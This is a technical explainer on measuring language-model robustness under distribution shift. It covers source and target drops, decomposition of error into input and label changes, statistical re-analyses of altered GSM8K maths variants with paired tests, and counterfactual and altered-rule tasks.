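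Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a strong positive linear relation between standard and shifted accuracy is a sign that the shifted set doesn't test for spurious features. A model that exploits a spurious feature gains accuracy on the standard set, where the feature helps, and loses accuracy on a shifted set where the feature points to the wrong answer. This is a problem for effective robustness, because its prediction of shifted accuracy is most reliable on the sets that, on this argument, test least well for spurious features. But a positive relation doesn't rule out reliance on these features, because better general ability can raise both accuracies even if every model relies somewhat on the same one.

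A line that fits well over a whole dataset can also hide groups of examples that don't follow it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 710 language models, ranging from BERT to GPT-2, on the CivilComments data. They then searched a shifted set of 52,823 comments for a subset on which models with higher standard accuracy did worse. The largest subset with a clearly negative correlation had about 25,000 comments, nearly half the total. The correlation also held on models they hadn't used in the search. But they selected the comments to produce this pattern, so an ordinary group of comments may not show it. The result still means that a model exactly on the line may have become worse on many examples.

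### A model trained on the new distribution

Effective robustness doesn't show how well a model could have done on the new data. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, estimate this by training the same kind of model on the new distribution. They call the original training distribution the source and the new one the target, and they use three scores:

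- SS is the score of a model trained and tested on the source.
- ST is the score of a model trained on the source and tested on the target.
- TT is the score of a model trained and tested on the target.

The source drop and the target drop measure the same cross-domain score against different starting points:

source drop = SS − ST

target drop = TT − ST

The difference between the two in-domain scores, SS − TT, is the in-domain difference. It is positive when the target is harder even for a model that trained on it. Adding and subtracting TT in the source drop gives

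source drop = SS − ST = (TT − ST) + (SS − TT) = target drop + in-domain difference

In Calderon and colleagues' example, a model trained on domain A scores 90 on A and 75 on both B and C. A model trained on B scores 80 on B, and one trained on C scores 70 on C.

| Shift | SS | ST | TT | Source drop | Target drop | In-domain difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 90 | 75 | 80 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
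| A to C | 90 | 75 | 70 | 15 | −5 | 20 |
| C to A | 70 | 80 | 90 | −10 | 10 | −20 |

The source drop is 15 points for both B and C. On B, training on the right data would recover only 5 of them. On C, the model from A does better than one trained on C, so the whole drop reflects a harder domain. Calderon and colleagues use maths problems to explain how this could happen. A model trained on school problems might solve the warm-up questions in a graduate textbook, while a model trained on the textbook alone might not learn even the basics because the material is too hard. In the last row, accuracy rises by 10 points when the model moves to an easier domain, but it is still 10 points lower than it would be if the model had been trained on that domain.

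If every domain serves equally often as source and target, the average source drop and the average target drop are equal, because SS and TT then have the same average. The two drops differ when researchers look only at hard targets, as they do with challenge sets. In Calderon and colleagues' full example, both drops average 2.5 points across six shifts. In the three shifts to a harder domain, the source drop averages 15 points and the target drop averages less than 2.

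#### How much of the drop came from harder domains

Calderon and colleagues measured both drops in more than 14,000 shifts, using 21 models and seven tasks that included sentiment, entailment, question answering and summarisation. Some models were fine-tuned, meaning trained further on the source domain. Others were few-shot models, which were given only a few worked examples in the prompt. For these, a shift meant that the examples came from a different domain than the question.

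In most tasks, fine-tuned models had positive source and target drops in more than half of the shifts, so real losses were common. A positive source drop with a negative target drop, as in domain C, was rarer but appeared in about half of the tasks. The largest drops show how much the two measures can differ for the same model. Aspect sentiment, in the table, is the task of finding which product features a review discusses and how it rates them.

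| Task | Model | Largest source drop | Largest target drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspect sentiment | GPT-3.5, few-shot | 37.0 | 2.4 |
| Sentiment | GPT-4, few-shot | 11.0 | 2.0 |
| Question generation | T5-large, fine-tuned | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| Aspect sentiment | RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 35.3 | 32.4 |
| Sentiment | RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 13.9 | 19.8 |

GPT-3.5's 37-point drop comes almost entirely from a harder domain, whereas RoBERTa lost a great deal by either measure.

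Calderon and colleagues report R², the share of the variation in the drops that the in-domain difference accounts for. For the source drop, it ranged across tasks from 0.27 to 0.96 for fine-tuned models and from 0.71 to 0.99 for few-shot models. For the target drop, it ranged from 0.02 to 0.60 for fine-tuned models and from 0.25 to 0.55 for few-shot models. They conclude that a large source drop often reflects a harder domain, but they don't give the percentage of large source drops that did.

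Part of that link is arithmetic, because the in-domain difference and the source drop both contain SS. If a model's cross-domain scores were all identical, R² would still be 0.60 with six domains and 0.75 with the three used for the few-shot models. Five of the seven fine-tuned tasks still have an R² well above 0.60. The other two, sentiment (0.34) and aspect sentiment (0.27), also had the largest average drops, about 3 and 23 points. So harder domains explain most of the variation in source drops where models transfer well, but much less where they transfer badly.

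#### Using the target drop on a counterfactual set

A team needs training data from the new distribution to calculate a target drop, and many counterfactual sets are only big enough for testing. The film reviews are an exception, because Kaushik and colleagues' workers edited far more reviews than the test set uses. Suppose the team uses its original recipe to train a model on edited reviews, and that model scores 75% on the counterfactual set. The target drop is then 15 points before the new method (75 − 60) and 5 points after it (75 − 70).

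That calculation keeps the reference score fixed, so it only restates the ten-point gain. The team would learn more by also using the new recipe to train a model on the edited reviews. If that model scores 85%, the target drop is still 15 points, which would mean the new recipe improved learning in general but didn't make the model better at handling the shift.

A reference model trained on edited reviews also has biases. It learns the reviews' recognisable style, and if the edits reverse the usual link between a genre and a label, it can use the reversed link. Both raise its score, so a large target drop on a counterfactual set doesn't necessarily mean that the model under test relies on the spurious feature.

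#### A 2026 comparison on real prompts

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, used the same kind of reference for chatbots. They took real prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and sorted them by month, type of user and location, which gave 192 shifts. For each shift, they trained one model on prompts from an earlier period or a different group, and an "oracle" model on prompts from the same group as the test. They then used GPT-4o to judge which model gave the better response.

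The model without the right training data lost 73% of comparisons on average. It lost 44% and won 37% when the prompts differed in time, but lost about 88% and won 1% or 2% when they differed in type of user or location.

A loss rate measures how often one response was worse, but not by how much, so these figures can't be compared directly with a target drop in points. A model that is slightly worse every time would lose every comparison. The gap between time and the other shifts may also come partly from the design. In the tests over time, the oracle trained on all months up to and including the test month, so its training data overlapped with the other model's, while in the other tests the two models had different data. Frequent users also tended to reuse the same templates, as Seegmiller and Preum note, so an oracle may have seen near-copies of the test prompts. The printed examples include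 a Paris prompt in French, although the study was meant to use only English prompts, so language may account for some of the difference between locations. Comparing two models trained on separate samples from the same group would show how much of the loss comes from the shift.

### Inputs that both distributions share

A target drop distinguishes a harder domain from poor transfer, but it doesn't show what changed between the domains. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) divides the drop into a part from different inputs and a part from a changed relation between inputs and labels. In its example, a model trained on data from West Virginia to predict whether people have a job is 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. Maryland may have more of the kinds of people whose employment is hard to predict, or people with the same characteristics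 may be more or less likely to have a job there than in West Virginia.

Call the training distribution P and the new one Q. For an input x, let R_P(x) be the model's error rate on that input when the labels follow the pattern in P, and R_Q(x) its error rate when they follow the pattern in Q. These can only be compared for inputs that occur in both distributions, since R_P(x) has no meaning for an input that never occurs in P. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of x in P and Q, then

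weight of x in S ∝ p(x) × q(x) ÷ [p(x) + q(x)]

Write E_P, E_Q and E_S for averages over the inputs in each distribution. The rise in error is then a telescoping sum, in which each intermediate term appears once with a plus and once with a minus:

E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + (E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]) + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

The middle bracket changes only the relation between input and label. The first bracket changes the inputs from P to the shared distribution, and the last changes them from the shared distribution to Q, both with that relation held fixed.

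In this invented example with three kinds of film review, the new site counts lukewarm reviews as negative more often than the old site does. It also has sarcastic reviews, which the old site lacks.

| Kind of review | Share in P | Share in Q | Share in S | Error under P | Error under Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 30% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| Lukewarm | 40% | 40% | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Sarcastic | 0% | 30% | 0% | none | 50% |

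The average error is 11% on the old site and 28.5% on the new one. On the shared inputs, it is 12.5% with the old labels and 17.5% with the new ones. The 17.5-point rise therefore splits into 1.5 points from the move to shared inputs, 5 points from the changed labels, and 11 points, mostly due to sarcasm, from the move to the new site's inputs.

Each part suggests a different remedy. If the first is large, the team can give more weight to the training examples that resemble the new data. If the changed relation matters most, the team may need new labels or more information about each input. If the last is large, the team should collect examples of the kinds the model hasn't seen. Cai and colleagues caution that the division between the first and last parts, which both concern the inputs, is somewhat arbitrary, and that it can help to think of them as similar.

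In practice, nobody knows p(x) and q(x), so Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to estimate which distribution an input came from. With equal numbers of examples from P and Q, each example is weighted by the classifier's probability that it came from the other distribution. Inputs that could have come from either distribution count most. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) later extended the split to single variables, such as one diagnosis in a hospital record.

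### Why shared inputs are scarce in text

Cai and colleagues tested their method on census data and satellite images. Census records often share age, education and other characteristics, but two collections of text rarely contain the same passage, so a tester must decide which passages are similar enough to count as shared. Seegmiller and Preum point out that text has many dimensions, is sparse and depends on context. They compared prompts using MAUVE, which measures how similar two collections of text are and is close to 1 when they match. Random samples of the same prompts scored 0.96 on average, while prompts from different locations scored about 0.05.

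With so little overlap, the second classifier can identify the origin of nearly every text. It then gives almost all texts a weight near zero, so the estimates depend on a few unusual examples. Edited film reviews may raise the same problem, since BERT could often distinguish them from the originals.

Cai and colleagues allow the tester to replace the full input with a summary, such as the model's internal representation or the label itself. More texts will then match, but differences the summary omits can be mistaken for a change in the relation between input and label. For instance, if the summary records only a review's genre and length, a sarcastic review will match a sincere one.

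*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tests a related method, which estimates a model's accuracy on new problems by adjusting for observable differences. On altered maths problems, the estimates were too high when only surface details such as numbers changed, and the error was larger when the logic of the solution changed. The paper proposes reporting a worst case instead, based on an assumption about how strongly unobserved differences affect accuracy. If the assumed effect is strong enough, the worst case reaches the true accuracy, but the tester has to justify how strong an effect they assume.

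For label-changing pairs, how much of the drop is attributed to different inputs and how much to a changed relation between input and label depends almost entirely on how the input is summarized. If the summary is the full text and the labels are right, the relation can't have changed, because a review has the same right answer in either set. The whole drop must then come from different inputs, although this can't be checked directly because the sets share no texts. If the summary is the film's genre, which the edits don't change, both sets have the same mix of inputs, so the whole drop is attributed to a changed relation. Neither result shows whether the model relies on genre or the edited reviews are harder for it to interpret.

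## Checking whether the altered questions are harder

Nobody has a good measure of how hard a film review is to interpret. Some causes of difficulty in school maths problems are easy to measure, such as the size of the numbers. Researchers have argued since 2024 about whether one set of altered maths problems is harder than the originals, and how much of the drop in models' accuracy comes from any added difficulty rather than from weak reasoning.

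### One hundred problems and 5,000 variants

Mirzadeh and colleagues, in their study that added irrelevant clauses to maths problems, also built a simpler test set without such clauses. They turned 100 randomly chosen problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of school maths problems, into templates with gaps for the names and numbers. They then filled in each template 50 times, which gave 5,000 variants.

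In one original question, a woman gets out 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew, then buys a tube of bouncy balls that brings the total to 62 toys. The solver has to work out that the tube held 14 balls. In one variant, the numbers are 71, 47, 30 and 238, and the same steps give an answer of 90.

Of the 25 models tested, 22 scored lower on the variants. Gemma 2 9B fell from 87.0% to 79.1% and Phi-3.5-mini from 88.0% to 82.1%, while GPT-4o barely changed, from 95.0% to 94.9%. Scores also differed across the 50 sets of variants, by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some models had seen the original problems in training. They interpreted these drops, and those caused by irrelevant clauses, as a failure to reason.

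They also changed the names and the numbers separately. When only the names changed, a model's scores stayed close to its original accuracy. When the numbers changed, the scores fell further and varied more. A model that had memorised the exact text should have trouble with new names too, so this result is some evidence against simple memorisation. It doesn't show which of the other explanations is right, because new numbers make a remembered answer wrong and can also make the arithmetic harder.

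### How much of the drop could be chance

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) argue in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR blog post, that the variation between sets is to be expected. If a model answers each question correctly with probability p, its score on N questions has a standard deviation of √[p(1 − p) ÷ N]. At 80% accuracy on 100 questions, that is 4 percentage points, so the best and worst of 50 sets would typically differ by about 18 points. The observed spread was smaller, probably because a model solves some problems nearly every time and others hardly ever, whatever numbers they contain.

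In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that someone who truly understands a problem should solve it every time, so success on a single problem shouldn't be a matter of chance. They accept that people make slips but think these are very rare in such simple sums. This argument is about consistency, which is a separate question from whether the variants lower accuracy overall. The two sides used different tests to check for that overall drop.

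Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original score as exact when they compared it with the 50 variant scores. For Phi-3.5-mini, the original score comes from only 100 answers and has a standard error of more than 3 points, while the average of the 50 variant scores has a standard error of about half a point. If we count only the smaller error, the 5.9-point drop looks far too large to be chance. If we count both, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time. This probability is the p-value, and researchers usually call a result significant only if it is below 5%.

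When Ivanova and colleagues tested each model separately, allowing for both sources of error, three models did significantly worse on the variants, one did significantly better, and 21 showed no significant difference. Mirzadeh and colleagues don't share these assumptions, but they concede that their results lose significance under them.

Small drops in many models can still add up to a clear trend. Ivanova and colleagues took the largest model from each of seven groups, to avoid counting closely related models several times, and found a significant drop across the seven (p = 0.047). With the smallest model from each, the p-value was 0.078. However, we can't infer the cause from agreement between models, because they all answered the same problems. If the variants are harder, all the models should do worse.

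Some evidence suggests that the variants are harder. In the toy problem, the original total was 62 and the answer was 14, but the template draws the total from between 100 and 500 and the answer from between 85 and 200. Ivanova and colleagues tested two models on plain additions and used the results to estimate how often each would get all three calculations in this problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges around the original values, a difference of 4.5 points, which is not much smaller than the model's whole drop. For the chat version of Llama 3 8B, the difference was only 0.8 points. These figures cover only one template, and the others may be closer to their originals.

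Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the arithmetic and judged that the range of numbers had not grown much. They found that Gemma 2 9B got 98.9% of the calculations it wrote out right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. This small gap compounds over several steps. If a problem takes four calculations and errors are independent, the model would get all four right 95.7% of the time at the GSM8K rate and 93.4% at the variants' rate, a difference of more than 2 points.

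### A regression with a baseline for each problem

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the 25 models again. They kept the results for individual problems, which the earlier critics didn't have, and used a mixed model, a regression that combines effects shared by all problems with a separate baseline for each one. If P is the probability that a language model solves a given version of template t, then

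ln[P ÷ (1 − P)] = β₀ + β₁ × variant + uₜ

- The left side is the log-odds of a right answer, the same scale as in the formula for effective robustness.
- β₀ is the log-odds for the original version of a typical problem.
- "Variant" is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant, so β₁ is the effect of altering the problem. Researchers usually report e^β₁, the odds ratio. An odds ratio of 0.5 means that alteration halves the odds of a right answer.
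- uₜ is the baseline for template t. It is positive for problems that the model finds easier than usual and negative for harder ones. The regression assumes that these baselines follow a normal distribution.

The baselines matter because a model tends to get the same result on different versions of a problem. The largest model, Gemma 2 27B, got either all 51 versions right or all 51 wrong for 56 of the 100 templates. The 5,000 variants therefore carry far less information than 5,000 unrelated questions would.

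To test how much the result depends on the choice of problems, Długosz and colleagues drew 100 templates at random from the set of 100, with repeats allowed, and kept each template's original problem and variants together. They fitted the regression to this sample and repeated the process 2,000 times. If nearly all the resulting β₁ values are below zero, the drop is unlikely to be due to a few unusual problems.

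The second regression adds a measure of how many digits a problem contains:

γ = sum of log₁₀(n) over all whole numbers n written in digits in the problem

ln[P ÷ (1 − P)] = β₀ + β₁ × variant + β₂ × (γ − average γ) + uₜ

A tenfold increase in one number adds 1 to γ. In this version, β₁ compares originals with variants that have the same γ, and β₂ is the effect of larger numbers. In the toy problem, γ is 5.1 for the original and 7.4 for the variant described above. For Phi-3.5-mini, each extra unit of γ multiplies the odds of a right answer by 0.74, so the larger numbers alone roughly halve the odds. If the model would solve the original 90% of the time, it would solve the variant about 82% of the time from this effect alone.

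Across the whole test set, the variants contained larger numbers than the originals. The share of numbers below a given size was up to 12 percentage points higher in the originals.

#### Eight models out of 20

Only eight of the 20 models changed significantly, all for the worse. In the table, the p-values are in brackets.

| Model | Originals | Variants | Odds ratio | Odds ratio at equal γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
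| Phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | 0.23 (<0.001) | 0.31 (<0.001) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% | 79.4% | 0.33 (0.013) | 0.59 (0.239) |
| Gemma 2B | 19.0% | 12.0% | 0.42 (0.030) | 0.49 (0.081) |
| Gemma 7B, chat version | 31.0% | 22.8% | 0.50 (0.043) | 0.58 (0.133) |
| Mistral 7B v0.1, chat version | 36.0% | 27.5% | 0.50 (0.025) | 0.66 (0.207) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.0% | 61.1% | 0.43 (0.024) | 0.40 (0.013) |
| Mathstral 7B | 82.0% | 75.1% | 0.47 (0.042) | 0.49 (0.046) |
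| Llama 3 8B | 55.0% | 47.4% | 0.49 (0.026) | 0.45 (0.013) |

After controlling for γ, the drops in four of the eight models were no longer significant. Długosz and colleagues conclude that the original claim about reasoning was premature and that the larger numbers partly or fully explain several of the drops.

The odds ratios support a weaker version of that second conclusion. Equalising γ accounts for about half of the effect on the log-odds scale for Phi-3.5-mini, but only about a fifth for Gemma 2B and the chat version of Gemma 7B. The p-values for these two Gemma models were already close to 0.05, so a small change was enough to move them past it. In the last three models in the table, γ explains almost none of the effect.

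A model may have been affected even if its result is not significant. Accuracy fell in 19 of the 20 models, by 5.3 points on average across all 20. For Gemma 2 27B, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.14 to 1.81, which is consistent with anything from a severe drop to a clear rise. The researchers would need more templates to narrow this interval. More variants would hardly help, because each template has only one original question.

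Some of the eight could also be false alarms. If no model had really changed, 20 tests with a 5% threshold would still produce one significant result on average. After a correction for this, only Phi-2's drop remains significant.

The re-run also casts doubt on two of the four differences that Ivanova and colleagues had found significant. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' published results, Gemma 7B and its chat version have the same score on the variants (25.6%), although they scored 50% and 33% on the original questions. The two versions of Llama 3 8B also share a score on the variants (74.6%). These matching scores look like copying errors. When Długosz and colleagues ran the models, Gemma 7B's score hardly changed (48.0% and 47.7%), and Llama 3 8B did worse on the variants, not better.

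#### Letting a computer do the arithmetic

Długosz and colleagues also gave the eight models four other prompts, two of which asked for a short Python program, so that a computer would do the arithmetic. With the simpler program format, Phi-2 solved 63.0% of the originals and 66.6% of the variants, which eliminated its 20-point drop. Equalising γ had removed only a small part of that drop. Either γ doesn't capture most of what makes arithmetic hard for Phi-2, or writing a program helps the model in some other way, for instance by making it keep track of the quantities.

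For five of the eight models, the drop was not significant with any of the four new prompts. Długosz and colleagues suspect that Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral had learned patterns tied to the original format. But they had chosen the eight models because of their drops in the first run, and drops selected this way tend to shrink in a second run by chance alone.

A single wrong answer can contain both arithmetic and reasoning mistakes, which are hard to separate when answers are scored only as right or wrong. On the toy problem, the chat version of Mistral 7B v0.1 made an arithmetic mistake when it added 71, 47 and 30 to get 158 instead of 148. It then made a reasoning mistake by subtracting the 238 toys from that sum, got a negative number and declared that the problem contained an error.

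γ is a rough measure, as Długosz and colleagues acknowledge. It leaves out fractions, decimals, number words such as "twice" and the size of the intermediate results. The models all had between 2 and 27 billion parameters and were already old by 2026, so the results say little about current systems.

### Why matched questions need a paired test

The mixed model works partly because it compares each variant with its own original. For Llama 3 8B, a test that treats the two scores as unrelated would give a p-value of about 0.13, while the mixed model gives 0.026. When every original has only one variant, McNemar's test makes the same kind of comparison without a regression.

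*Reasoning, Code, or Both* (Kutakh, 2026) provides suitable data from a more recent model. Kutakh sampled 1,000 of the 5,000 variants and had Claude Haiku 4.5 solve each one and its original in three ways: by reasoning in words, by writing one program, and by writing a program step by step. A pair "broke" if the model solved only the original, was "fixed" if the model solved only the variant, and "stayed" if both answers were right or both were wrong.

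| Method | Original | Variant | Broke | Fixed | Stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in words | 97.9% | 96.6% | 18 | 5 | 977 |
| One program | 97.2% | 95.5% | 31 | 14 | 955 |
| Step-by-step program | 96.4% | 95.0% | 25 | 11 | 964 |

For reasoning in words, the full two-by-two table is:

| | Variant right | Variant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 961 | 18 |
| Original wrong | 5 | 16 |

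The 961 pairs with two right answers add equally to both scores, and the 16 pairs with two wrong answers add nothing to either. The 1.3-point drop comes entirely from the other 23 pairs. If the alteration made no difference, each of those pairs would be as likely to break as to be fixed, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 5, in either direction, is about 1%. For larger numbers, a tester can use the approximation

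χ² = (broke − fixed)² ÷ (broke + fixed)

and call the difference significant at the 5% level if the result is above 3.84. Here it is 169 ÷ 23, or 7.3. A test that ignored the pairing would give a p-value of about 0.07 for the same drop.

Kutakh compared the three methods using a chi-squared test that assumes independent groups, and got a p-value of 0.096. All three methods were tested on the same problems, so the groups weren't independent, as the paper acknowledges. Readers can't calculate a correct p-value from the published counts, because the counts don't show which problems broke under more than one method. Suppose all 18 problems that broke under reasoning in words also broke with one program. Then 13 problems broke only with the program and none only with words, which gives a p-value of 0.0002. If no problem broke under both, the comparison is 31 to 18, and the p-value is about 0.09.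 Studies of this kind should therefore publish their results for each problem.

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent of one another, which is also untrue of these data. The 1,000 variants come from 100 templates, so each original appears about ten times. Both programming methods failed 9 times out of 11 on variants of one problem about corn and cannoli, although nearly all answers to the original were right. For either method, this template may account for more than a quarter of the pairs where the original was answered correctly and the variant was not. The p-value of 1% for reasoning in words is therefore too low. Resampling whole templates, as Długosz and colleagues did, would give a better p-value.

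The same pairing helps the team that retrained its model, since both versions answered the same counterfactual questions. The earlier standard error of about 3 points for the ten-point gain on 488 questions was calculated as if the two scores were independent. Suppose the new version got 69 questions right that the old one got wrong, and lost 20 that the old one got right. The standard error of the gain is only 1.9 points. Pairing makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct for difficulty, so if the variants are harder than the originals, a paired test will detect that too.

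### Tasks with altered rules

*Reasoning or Reciting* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) changes the rules of a task instead of the numbers in a problem. In one of its 11 tasks, the model adds two-digit numbers in base 9, which has no digit 9, so 27 + 62 = 100. In others, it runs programs in a version of Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero, or judges chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. A model that has learned a general procedure for the task should do about as well under the new rule.

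A model might fail an altered question because it ignored or misread the rule. For each task, Wu and colleagues therefore added a much easier question whose answer changes under the new rule. For base 9, they asked which number comes next. The number after 28 is 30, and a model that answers 29 is still counting in base 10.

GPT-4 usually passed these checks but did much worse on the altered tasks than on the normal ones, as did GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models relied partly on procedures that work only under the usual rules. All four models date from 2023. The checks are also limited, because a model can know which number follows 28 in base 9 and still fail to carry digits.

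Wu and colleagues concede that they can't guarantee the altered questions are as hard as the originals, and that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist. For example, base 11 has an extra digit to handle, and sums in base 9 tend to be longer. Their best evidence that difficulty isn't the whole explanation is that the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. It's hard to see why base 16, with its six extra digits, would be easier than base 11 if familiarity played no part.

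#### Shuffled alphabets

In another altered-rule task, the model gets a shuffled alphabet that begins x y l k w b f z t and has to work out what "k w b f" becomes if "q a h v" becomes "q a h m". In the shuffled order, m comes two places after v, so the last letter moves two places, from f to t, and the answer is "k w b t". Two groups of critics had found that GPT models did worse on such puzzles than on ones with the normal alphabet, and took this as a sign that the models' success on analogies depended on familiar material.

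Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) offer a different explanation in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. Finding the letter two places after v requires counting in a shuffled alphabet but not in a familiar one, and language models were bad at counting. The researchers let GPT-4 write and run code, which it mostly used to look up the positions of letters. Without code, GPT-4 did much worse than people, but with code the difference was not significant. On one type of puzzle, GPT-4 got nine out of ten wrong even with code available, and in those nine it hadn't used code to measure the interval between the letters.

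However, Webb and colleagues also let GPT-4 reason at length when it could use code, but told it to give only the answer when it couldn't. Some of the improvement may come from the reasoning, and a third condition with reasoning but no code would have separated the two effects. The comparison with people also used just 120 puzzles for GPT-4 with code, of which it solved 70, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

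The human results are still useful. People also found puzzles with an interval of two harder than those with an interval of one, so at least part of the effect of a larger interval isn't specific to language models.

#### False premises and longer arguments

*Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025) kept the rules of logic the same and changed whether the statements were true. For example, "all Siamese are cats" and "all cats are felines" imply that all Siamese are felines, which is true. "All felines are cats" and "all cats are Siamese" imply that all felines are Siamese, which is false, though the reasoning is equally valid. Across 11 models and six datasets, accuracy averaged 72% when the content agreed with common knowledge and 58% when it conflicted.

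If conflicting problems were harder because the model loses track of long arguments, the gap should grow with the argument's length. Joishy and colleagues added steps to the problems in their dataset and found that the gap stayed about the same. This counts against length as the explanation, but it is weaker evidence about difficulty in general, because the extra steps hardly lowered accuracy. Negation did make the problems harder, and the gap varied with that difficulty. Accuracy was 84% for argument forms without negation and 73% for forms with it, and the gap exceeded 30 points for two of the forms with negation.

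Changing the prompt provides better evidence. The gap halved to 7 points when Joishy and colleagues first asked the model whether the conclusion was true in reality, and only then whether it followed from the premises. The problems were the same, so at least half of the original gap can't be a fixed property of the questions.

### Estimating difficulty from test results

For many alterations, there is nothing as convenient as digits to count. A tester can then estimate the difficulty of each question from how often others answer it correctly, using item response theory, which comes from educational testing. In its simplest form, the Rasch model,

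ln[P ÷ (1 − P)] = θ − b

where P is the probability of a right answer, θ is the ability of the model under test and b is the difficulty of the question. The baselines in the mixed model also measure difficulty, but an original and its variants share one baseline, so these can't show whether the variants are harder. Here each version needs its own b, and the estimates have to come from a reference group of other models or of people.

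This can be used to correct an adversarial benchmark, a test set whose makers altered questions to make models fail. The tester works out θ from the original questions, predicts the score on the altered ones from their b values, and treats only the shortfall from that prediction as a lack of robustness. Suppose the alterations cut the reference group's odds of a right answer to a third of what they were, so b rises by ln 3, or about 1.1. A model that scores 90% on originals of equal difficulty has odds of 9 to 1, so its expected odds on the altered questions are 3 to 1, or 75%. The team's model scored 60% on the altered questions before retraining and 70% afterwards, so its shortfall fell from 15 points to 5. Without the correction, the shortfall would appear to have fallen from 30 points to 20.

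Whether the altered questions appear harder depends largely on the reference group. If every model in the group relies on a film's genre to judge a review, reviews that break the link between genre and rating will be hard for all of them. The difficulty estimates will include that shared weakness, so a model with the same weakness will show no shortfall. People are a better reference group when they ignore the feature that the models rely on. Makers of adversarial benchmarks also often keep an alteration because a particular model failed on it, so that model should be left out of the group.

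#### When the adjustment removes the weakness

The same problem can arise with a measure that involves no reference group. Larger numbers need more arithmetic and are rarer in training data, and Długosz and colleagues designed γ to capture both. Controlling for γ makes sense when testing whether a model picks the right operations, but it removes part of the effect under study when testing whether the model depends on numbers it has often seen.

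Wu and colleagues describe a similar case with melodies. They asked models for a particular note of a well-known tune, either in its usual key or in a different one. Both keys should be about equally easy for a model that has learned the tune as a pattern of intervals. If a model has learned only the notes in the usual key, it has to recall the note and then shift it to answer in a different key. The task is harder for that model only because of what it memorised, so adjusting for the extra step would hide the weakness that the test was meant to find.

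Before adjusting for difficulty, a tester can ask whether the altered question would still be harder for a solver without the suspected weakness. Adding three-digit numbers takes more work than adding one-digit numbers even for someone who has never seen the original problem, so this difficulty doesn't come from having memorised the original. But a solver who knows the intervals doesn't need the second step in the melody task. Counting through a shuffled alphabet is extra work for everyone, so a test of analogies should allow for it, but a test of whether a model can cope with unfamiliar material arguably should not.

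A better design can make much of the adjustment unnecessary. If Mirzadeh and colleagues had replaced each number with another of the same length, and kept the answers at their original length too, the original and altered questions would have involved nearly the same number of digits. Changing only the names leaves the arithmetic unchanged.

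## How gains are reported across subsets of the data

Even if the altered questions are no harder than the originals, a model may have improved on only some of them, or only because it trained on more data. The best-known results on film reviews come from Kaushik and colleagues, who trained models on original reviews, edited reviews or both, and tested each model on 488 original and 488 edited reviews. The table gives the accuracy of BERT and of a support vector machine (SVM), a simple classifier that assigns a weight to each word.

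| Training reviews | SVM on originals | SVM on edits | BERT on originals | BERT on edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 3,400, half of them edited | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 19,000 original | 87.8% | 60.9% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| 19,000 original and 1,700 edited | 87.8% | 76.2% | 93.2% | 93.9% |

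The first two rows contain everything needed for the source drop and the target drop.

| Shift | Model | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original to edited | SVM | 29.0 | 40.2 |
| Original to edited | BERT | 5.2 | 8.6 |
| Edited to original | SVM | 32.9 | 21.7 |
| Edited to original | BERT | 10.4 | 7.0 |

For models trained on original reviews and tested on edited ones, the target drop was larger than the source drop. The edited reviews were therefore easier to learn than the originals, probably because the workers often reversed a review's sentiment with the same few words, such as "great", "best" and "bad".

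The main gain is in BERT's accuracy on edited reviews, which rose from 82.2% to 95.1% when edited reviews were added to its training data, but this also doubled the number of training reviews. Doubling the data with ordinary reviews instead gives 86.1%, so about 4 of the 13 points come from quantity alone. The other 9 points are nearly five standard errors, too large a gain to be explained by which reviews happened to be in the test set. On original reviews, the model trained with edited reviews scored 1.7 points lower than the one trained on the same amount of ordinary data, a difference of less than one standard error.

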